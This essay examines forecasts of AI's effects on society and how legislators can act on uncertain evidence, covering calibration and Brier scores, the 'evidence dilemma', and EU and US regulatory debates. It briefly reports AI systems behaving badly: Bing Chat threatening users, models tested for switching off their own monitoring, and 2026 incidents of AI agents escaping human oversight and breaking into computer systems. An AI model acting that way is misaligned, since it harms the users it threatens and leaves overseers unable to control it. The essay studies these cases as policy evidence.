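# Forecasting AI's effects on society, and how to legislate on uncertain forecasts

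## Forecasts, effects and the two ways an AI law can miss

Forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and how they will change employment, economic growth, crime and other parts of public life, preferably with probabilities and dates. Legislators depend on such estimates whether or not they write them down. A bill may take years to pass and more years to take effect, and by then it will govern systems that did not exist when drafting began. Legislators who vote for or against it are therefore partly betting on what those systems will do.

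Experts' forecasts differ, in some cases by decades. Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can handle a wide variety of tasks. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people who seem to contradict one another are predicting different things, and that part is fairly easy to resolve.

### Capability, diffusion and effect

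A claim such as "AI will replace most accountants by 2032" combines three predictions: that AI systems will be able to do accountants' work, that firms will hand the work over to them, and that firms will then employ fewer accountants. The first is a capability forecast, a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, such as how they will score on a test. The second is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and people. The third is an effect forecast, a prediction about what AI will change in society.

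A forecaster could predict exactly what an AI model will be able to do and still be badly wrong about its effect on jobs. Suppose a model appears next spring that prepares company accounts as accurately as an experienced accountant. Someone still has to build a product around it, connect it to clients' ledgers and settle who pays for its mistakes. Large firms may buy the product at once while small ones wait five years. Even if every firm adopts it, employment could stay about the same, because clients may order more accounts if they become cheap.

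In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the chain more finely, into invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (the decision to use a product). They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative economic effects to take decades.

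Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects things like productivity or national security. They point out that computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

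A small change in the question can greatly change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound nearly the same to a lay reader, so a legislator who hears either date needs to know which question the researchers were answering.

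Test scores also do not directly measure AI's diffusion or effects. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report finds that diffusion was very uneven. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

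The kind of forecast a law needs depends on its purpose. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should follow capabilities, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it. Labour and education policy can wait for economic effects to appear, because these usually come more slowly and leave time to adjust. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though it assumes that economic effects will continue to come slowly.

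### Probabilities, and how to check them

No single outcome can prove a 30% forecast wrong, but an observer can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of ten events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance each, about three should happen. If the events are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see two, three or four of them happen only about 70% of the time, so a fair test takes many more than ten forecasts.

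Weather forecasters were among the first to run such tests. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is reasonable. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, so the forecasts were informative, but the high probabilities were much too high. A user who knew this could have corrected for it.

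Users can rarely check an AI forecaster's track record. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. No expert has a track record on artificial general intelligence, because it has not yet arrived in a form that settles the question.

Brier's paper also introduced what is now called the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In an invented example, a finance ministry economist gives an 80% chance that call centres will employ fewer people two years from now, and a trade union researcher gives 40%.

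| | Employment falls | Employment does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Economist (80%) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Union researcher (40%) | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

Because the forecast is confident, the economist scores very well in one case and very badly in the other. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, and 0.30 by stating 100%. This is useful in politics, where witnesses have reasons to exaggerate in both directions, but only if someone later scores the forecasts.

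A score also needs a comparison, usually with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. In Brier's worked example it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on the scale used here. (The figures in the 1950 paper are twice as large because Brier added up the squared gaps for both rain and no rain.) A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. Similarly, an adviser who gives every possible AI harm a 30% chance might be well calibrated and still leave a legislature with no idea which harm to deal with.

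With AI, the difficulty is deciding which past events count as similar. Sarma and colleagues mention two candidates. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, reached 100 million users within two months. Forecasters will expect AI to change society slowly if they start from the factories and quickly if they start from ChatGPT. The two figures do not conflict, since the first concerns an effect and the second concerns the number of users, but they can easily seem to if effects and adoption are not treated as separate questions.

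Even a well-calibrated forecast may leave out what a legislator most wants to know, which is how much a bill would change the outcome. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a water utility within five years at 20%. That figure doesn't show whether a bill would cut the chance to 8%, which would justify considerable effort, or only to 19%, which probably would not. Conditional forecasts provide this information by predicting what would happen if a given event occurred or a given policy were adopted. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because so few are conditional.

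A forecast of what would happen if a bill passed can't be scored if the legislature rejects the bill. Such a forecast also doesn't necessarily show the law's effect. Legislatures tend to pass security laws after a scare, so a forecaster may expect more attacks if the law passes than if it fails, without believing that the law would cause them. Whoever commissions the forecast has to ask what difference the law itself would make.

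### Irrelevant laws and extreme laws

A law is irrelevant if it does not cover the systems or conduct that cause the effect, or if people do not follow it and officials do not enforce it. A compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, can become irrelevant if developers improve their systems by increasing the computation done when people use them. Bengio and colleagues describe this shift as already under way.

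An extreme law imposes restrictions, or bans on restrictions, that go far beyond what AI's likely effects justify. An example would be a statute that confined all advanced AI research to a few licensed laboratories because of one untested scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of error, and argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

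Whether a law is extreme depends on the evidence behind it as well as its strictness. An outright ban on a product may be proportionate if the product has well-documented victims and no legitimate use. Laws that limit regulation also rest on forecasts. A statute that forbade every local government to regulate AI for ten years would assume that nothing will happen in that time that local rules ought to address. If the evidence for that forecast is thin, the statute is as disproportionate as a ban on research would be.

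A proportionate law takes into account how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a 2% chance of a catastrophe may justify stronger measures than a 60% chance of a nuisance. People also differ in how much risk they will accept and what they would give up to avoid it. Two legislators can therefore agree on the forecasts and still vote differently without either being mistaken.

The same law can fail in both ways, for instance by imposing heavy duties on developers who were never the source of the trouble. Either failure can begin with confusing capability with effect. A legislature that takes "AI will be able to do this by next year" to mean "this will happen by next year" may pass emergency measures against something that slow adoption would have delayed for a decade. One that sees no effect yet and concludes that the capability does not exist may write rules that are out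 of date by the day they take effect.

### The evidence dilemma

Legislators would avoid most of these errors if they could wait until the facts were in, but a government that waits for firm proof may leave its people exposed to serious harm in the meantime. Yet "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, which calls this problem the "evidence dilemma".

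They trace the dilemma to a difference in speed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years and evidence about effects on society is slow to collect. Developers also hold much of the relevant information, including their own test results, and do not always publish it. A legislature that waits may therefore learn less than it hoped, because some of the evidence will not come out unless a law requires it.

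The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. The 2026 edition is more pessimistic about early action, which it says may be harmful as well as useless. The word "entrenching" matters because if legislators could easily repeal a bad rule, acting early would carry little risk and the dilemma would be much milder.

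Not everyone thinks the two risks deserve equal suspicion. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They add that calls for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. That history is a good reason to question the motives of those who ask for more evidence, but it cannot settle whether a given AI risk is real, since people with a stake in the outcome may be right that evidence is missing.

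People disagree about how much evidence an AI law needs. Some think legislators should act only on effects that have been demonstrated. Others think they should act before anyone has demonstrated harm, at least where the harm could be too large or too sudden to correct afterwards. A third group thinks the law should first require developers to produce evidence, and should state in advance which findings will trigger stricter duties.

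## The case for legislating on effects that have been demonstrated

People can want legislators to wait for demonstrated effects without thinking that AI is weak or harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, make the fullest case for this position. They argue that AI's effects are hard to foresee, that most arrive slowly enough for people to respond, and that they depend on decisions firms and governments make long after a model is developed. If they are right, a law based on a guess about those effects will probably restrict the wrong thing.

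### From capability to effect

The argument starts with the gap between passing a test and doing a job. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of test-takers on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly rewards legal knowledge, while a lawyer's harder tasks, such as preparing a court filing, have no single right answer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, but the argument is more about the tests than about any particular model.

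Organisations also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, for instance whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already found.

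Where mistakes do little harm, many people may adopt a tool but use it only occasionally. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now out of date, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it. Factories waited a long time for gains from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Radiology is a more recent case. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but according to the British magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily in radiology, later had 55% more of them.

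Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. After the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor, Waymo.

Those who want proof before legislation admit that social media is a serious difficulty for their position. Regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. A car crash has an obvious cause, but a gradual change in teenagers' mental health does not, so a legislature that insists on proof may wait indefinitely even though the harm is real.

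Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that forecasters are worse at predicting AI's social effects than its capabilities. AI companions and chatbot-related delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI did not happen. Their best example is Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. They found its technical predictions remarkably accurate and its social ones mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record proves little, but it fits their view that legislators should prepare to react instead of relying on predictions.

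### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. To prepare for shocks, they want governments to build early warning systems, require reports of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and help defenders of critical software adopt AI. These measures would be useful whether AI turned out to resemble electricity or something far more dangerous. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

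They prefer this to a compromise between the rival camps because some policies that reduce one danger increase another. Licensing a handful of developers might help governments control a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everything built on it. Publishing powerful models has the opposite advantages and drawbacks.

Some policies on their list are riskier than others. They acknowledge that encouraging open models and dividing authority among many regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend both, provided governments stay ready to change course. They are betting on their own forecast, and although they present the bet as reversible, a government that repeals a subsidy for open models cannot recall the models people have already downloaded.

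Most of these measures do not depend on AI having already harmed anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor require strong evidence for restrictions on what people may build, publish or use, but much less for gathering information and strengthening defences. This position is more plausible than a rule against acting early.

### Why they reject probabilities of catastrophe

Advocates of restrictions often cite experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard these estimates because none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for extinction. They don't object to forecasts of test scores or economic effects, since forecasters can build up a record on such questions.

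Forecasters estimating the risk that AI will cause human extinction lack the records and theory available for some other risks. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as base rates for AI, but neither is much help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

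That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
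| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a legislature can't simply trust whichever forecaster has the better record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never states a figure below 1%. That forecaster might put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high, and the expected Brier score would be only about 0.0001 worse. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score.

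The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than a forecasting tournament includes, and a good record on other kinds of rare events might not carry over to AI. So their conclusion still holds, but their figure overstates the obstacle.

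They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This argument is plausible, but it does not show how large the bias is.

None of this shows that the risk is low. A reader of the essay pointed out that the same uncertainty undermines its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities help hold forecasters to account and are a useful complement to scenario planning.

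Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, because a liberal state should not limit it on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a principle of political philosophy, so better data would not settle whether it is right. Someone who thinks a government is as responsible for disasters it fails to prevent as for those it causes will not accept it.

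### Few new laws, or strict laws on present harms

People who accept this standard of evidence can still disagree about how much law AI needs. Some think existing law is mostly enough. For example, a bank that discriminates against borrowers may break the same law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. On this view, a new AI statute often duplicates an old one, and its definitions may soon be out of date. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark could rely more on adapting its current rules if AI is "normal" but might need entirely new institutions if it is not.

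Others want strict new laws because they think AI is already hurting people through biased decisions, deepfakes, surveillance and worse working conditions. They consider the evidence on some of these harms good enough to act on now. Some add that talk of catastrophe diverts attention. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a focus on extinction distracts from harms anyone can already observe, and that legislators should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence.

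Legislatures have limited time, so such diversion is possible. But the post only offers an argument and does not measure what legislators would otherwise have done. The two agendas also overlap, since incident reports and whistleblower protections can expose both discrimination and dangerous failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into either group. They point out that most high-risk industries already face heavy regulation whether or not they use AI, which sounds like an argument for few new laws. But they say governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, and that if AI is normal technology, inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks.

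### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" systems, which produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, followed an observed harm. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to worldwide outrage that year over such images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

The EU already had a suitable bill in progress, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 and which was meant to simplify the AI Act. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament set out amendments that included a new ban on nudification systems, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it in June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites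 the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December.

About nine months passed between Parliament's amendments and a ban that companies had to obey, which is fast for EU legislation. The ban would probably have taken longer without an existing bill to attach it to. The delay was longer for the first people in the pictures, who were harmed before the outrage began.

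Legislators responded more to visible victims than to statistics. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that the apps affect real people, "overwhelmingly women", and exist to humiliate and degrade them. Legislators probably did not need a precise count of victims to judge a ban proportionate, because the harm is easy to recognise and apps built to cause it have little legitimate use.

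The ban goes beyond apps designed for abuse. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it also prohibits placing a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A company can therefore break the law by releasing a general image generator without these measures, even if nobody has yet misused it. Once a kind of harm has been demonstrated, legislators can reasonably act early against new sources of it. This approach is in some tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model.

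The package also fits poorly with the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and policing. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the package as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. In this case, the EU delayed protections against everyday harms for economic reasons, not because of fears of extinction.

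### Harms too costly to observe first

The EU could wait until people had been harmed and then legislate to protect everyone else. That approach would not be sensible for an engineered pandemic. If the first one kills a million people, a law passed nine months later is too late to serve its main purpose. This is the main objection to requiring demonstrated effects before legislating. Slow adoption of AI does not answer it, because an attacker needs only one working system and does not have to retrain staff.

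The journalist Derek Thompson raised a version of this objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He largely accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but argued that it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, which could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification when a measure responds to harm nobody has yet seen, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or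 bypasses the normal legislative process.

They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps eventually on research. In the meantime, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so there are several places to stop it.

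This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. It is weaker against a short delay, since a few months could give defenders time to repair the systems a new model can break into. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this when they say that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

Their alternative also depends on governments investing in resilience. They call the American record so far "underwhelming" and blame a political system with too many points where someone can block action. A legislature that rejects restrictions in favor of resilience, but then does not pay for resilience, has no answer to the objection.

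### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor would be most likely to change their view if there were evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development by automating AI research. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. By July 2026 the claim had become more conditional. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

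In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress towards AI self-improvement and give early warning of it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that leading AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research: expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. The organisation plans to repeat the test with newer models. Its founders still think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The argument against catastrophe probabilities also seems unchanged, and the May 2026 essay argues about misuse without estimating the chance of disaster.

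Other findings would also count against them. They have said that rapid adoption in high-stakes work could leave regulators too little time to act, and that restricting cyber capabilities might make sense if AI came to help attackers more than defenders. They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These tests are useful, but they have no numerical thresholds, so people could disagree about whether AI has passed them.

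Someone who thinks existing law is enough should reconsider if they see a serious harm that it does not cover. Those who regard catastrophe as a distraction might be persuaded by a near miss, such as a foiled attack in which AI had supplied a step the attackers could not have managed alone.

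## The case for legislating before harm is demonstrated

Some people want legislators to act before harm is demonstrated because they doubt that legislators who wait for proof will see a fair sample of the evidence. What researchers know about AI at any moment depends on what companies chose to disclose, what was easy to measure and what has already gone wrong, so legislators who wait will keep missing some kinds of risk.

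Advocates of early legislation are arguing against some politicians' demand for evidence before regulating. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of the US Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties it aimed to prevent.

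### Why the evidence is incomplete

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Bing Chat hurt nobody, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the failure. Companies also have legal reasons not to record safety concerns. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put such concerns in an email, because an opposing lawyer may one day read it to a jury. Unless the law requires documentation, a company that records its concerns can end up worse off in court than one that does not.

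Other harms go unnoticed because they are hard to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model will insult an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to, but the model may still show subtler bias in the words and ideas it associates with different groups. Safety tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many of these tests mostly measured a model's general capabilities.

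A lack of past accidents is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. But a spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch would still have a 39% chance of surviving its first nine. A run of harmless AI releases is even harder to interpret, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

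Most of these examples involve missed harms, but the bias can also make harms look worse than they are. A researcher whose funding depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to publicise alarming results, as does a company that markets itself as careful. Incomplete evidence is a good reason to distrust an absence of reported harms, but it doesn't show that hidden harms exist.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

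Casper and colleagues present three quotations with the subjects blanked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations are hard to tell apart. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from the 2024 congressional letter against California's bill. The paper also reports that five of the 17 signatories of a well-known article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose.

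The two cases differ in how much evidence of harm existed. By 1965 scientists had been publishing studies of smokers and lung cancer for 15 years, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The doctor was asking Congress to disregard strong evidence of deaths that had already happened, while the opponents of SB 1047 were saying, correctly, that nobody had yet observed the casualties in question. Tobacco therefore supports a narrower claim, that an industry may go on demanding proof long after it has been given enough. That warning is much more relevant to AI harms that researchers have already documented, such as biased decisions, than to an engineered pandemic.

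Global warming is a closer match, since by 1990 physicists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat but most of the damage still lay ahead. The ozone layer is closer still, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and they looked for it because of the prediction. The United States acted on that forecast, which proved right, when it banned most aerosol sprays containing the suspected chemicals in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

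But the ozone forecast relied on chemistry that laboratories could check, and manufacturers had substitutes for most of the sprays. Researchers can also check some AI risks, for instance by testing whether a model helps a novice with virology or tries to switch off its own monitoring, but no experiment yet shows whether people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

All these precedents are also warnings that came true. Casper and colleagues do not count the false alarms, so their precedents cannot show how far to trust warnings in general. The industries also differ. In 1965 tobacco companies were denying that their product killed people, whereas the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, though they may still oppose a particular law. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomes their requests in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to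 Sit on its Hands* (2026). He prefers the precedent of social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance about AI is a reason to pass some laws and possibly to postpone others. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to pass process rules quickly, because these cost less and supply the missing information.

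The paper sets out 15 goals for process regulation and compares seven jurisdictions' progress on them in February 2025. The right-hand column includes some measures that governments had only proposed.

| Goal | Fully in place | Partly in place or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil, China |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | US |
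| Basic facts about each model and its intended uses | EU | Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea |
| Developers' own risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea | Canada, China |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Documented security measures | EU | China |
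| Documented use of computing power | None | EU, US |
| Documented shutdown procedures | Brazil | Canada, EU |
| Documents available to regulators and, redacted, to the public | None | Canada, China, EU, South Korea |
| Courts may compare a developer's documents with its competitors' | None | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistleblower protections | China, EU | None |
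| Incident reporting | Brazil, EU | None |

The EU met nine goals in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States each met only one in full, by having an institute. The comparison overstates Brazil's progress, because its bill had passed only the Senate, and it predates the frontier AI laws of California and other American states. It also covers what governments had written down, which may differ from what companies do.

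Developers could object to the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Another worry is that paperwork will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That is mostly convincing, although an agency with a complete register of large models may be tempted to start licensing them whatever the register shows.

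Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so the two camps mostly agree on many of these goals. They disagree about whether a government should restrict a model that has not yet caused harm, a question that the arguments for process rules don't settle.

### Restrictions under uncertainty

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to calculate the risks precisely. If the state could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, many existing laws would have to be repealed.

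This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks legislators shouldn't act on unquantified risks, but it doesn't show that acting on them usually turns out well. European governments restricted genetically modified crops for decades, and in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food.

For catastrophic risks, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of leaving AI alone is extinction and the worst result of regulating it is slower growth, maximin favours regulation. The rule appeals to people who distrust probabilities because it doesn't use any. Taken literally, however, it would forbid almost everything, since most technologies have some conceivable path to disaster. Tokson therefore applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial",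 which somebody has to judge. Maximin also gives little guidance when both options could end terribly, and regulation could, for example if a licensing system left one government in sole control of advanced AI.

Tokson argues that the risk is nontrivial by citing a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median of 3%, so estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how. Tokson also suggests estimating the risk in steps, by multiplying the chance that someone builds superhuman AI, the chance that its goals then conflict with people's, and the chance that it would then wipe them out. Each step has rough precedents, such as chess programs that beat every human player, or invasive animals that drove native species extinct. But multiplying the probabilities also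 compounds any disagreement about them. If reasonable people could put each step anywhere between 10% and 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%.

Even a range this wide can justify action when the stakes are high. Suppose, in a made-up example, that delaying a model for three months costs $2 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. If the delay had only a 10% chance of working, the threshold would be 2%. In either case, a legislature that required the chance of catastrophe to exceed 50% before acting would be setting the threshold far too high.

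By the same calculation, a government using the 0.2% threshold would delay about 500 models for every catastrophe it prevented, and 499 of those models would have been harmless. Waiting for proof would avoid the unnecessary delays but allow the one catastrophe. Both policies require a guess about the probability, since a legislature that allows a model's release is betting that the risk is low.

### Who must prove what before the US Congress

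When nobody can be sure whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The late-2026 federal proposals differ sharply on who that should be.

Supporters of early legislation no longer rely on predictions alone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the debate after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding safety standards. Its letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems. The signatories think these incidents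 make it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents show that companies can lose control of their agents, but they are much weaker evidence that a loss of control would be catastrophic.

| Proposal | Before release | To stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | The regulator withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test the model against government standards | The Commerce Secretary judges it unacceptably dangerous |
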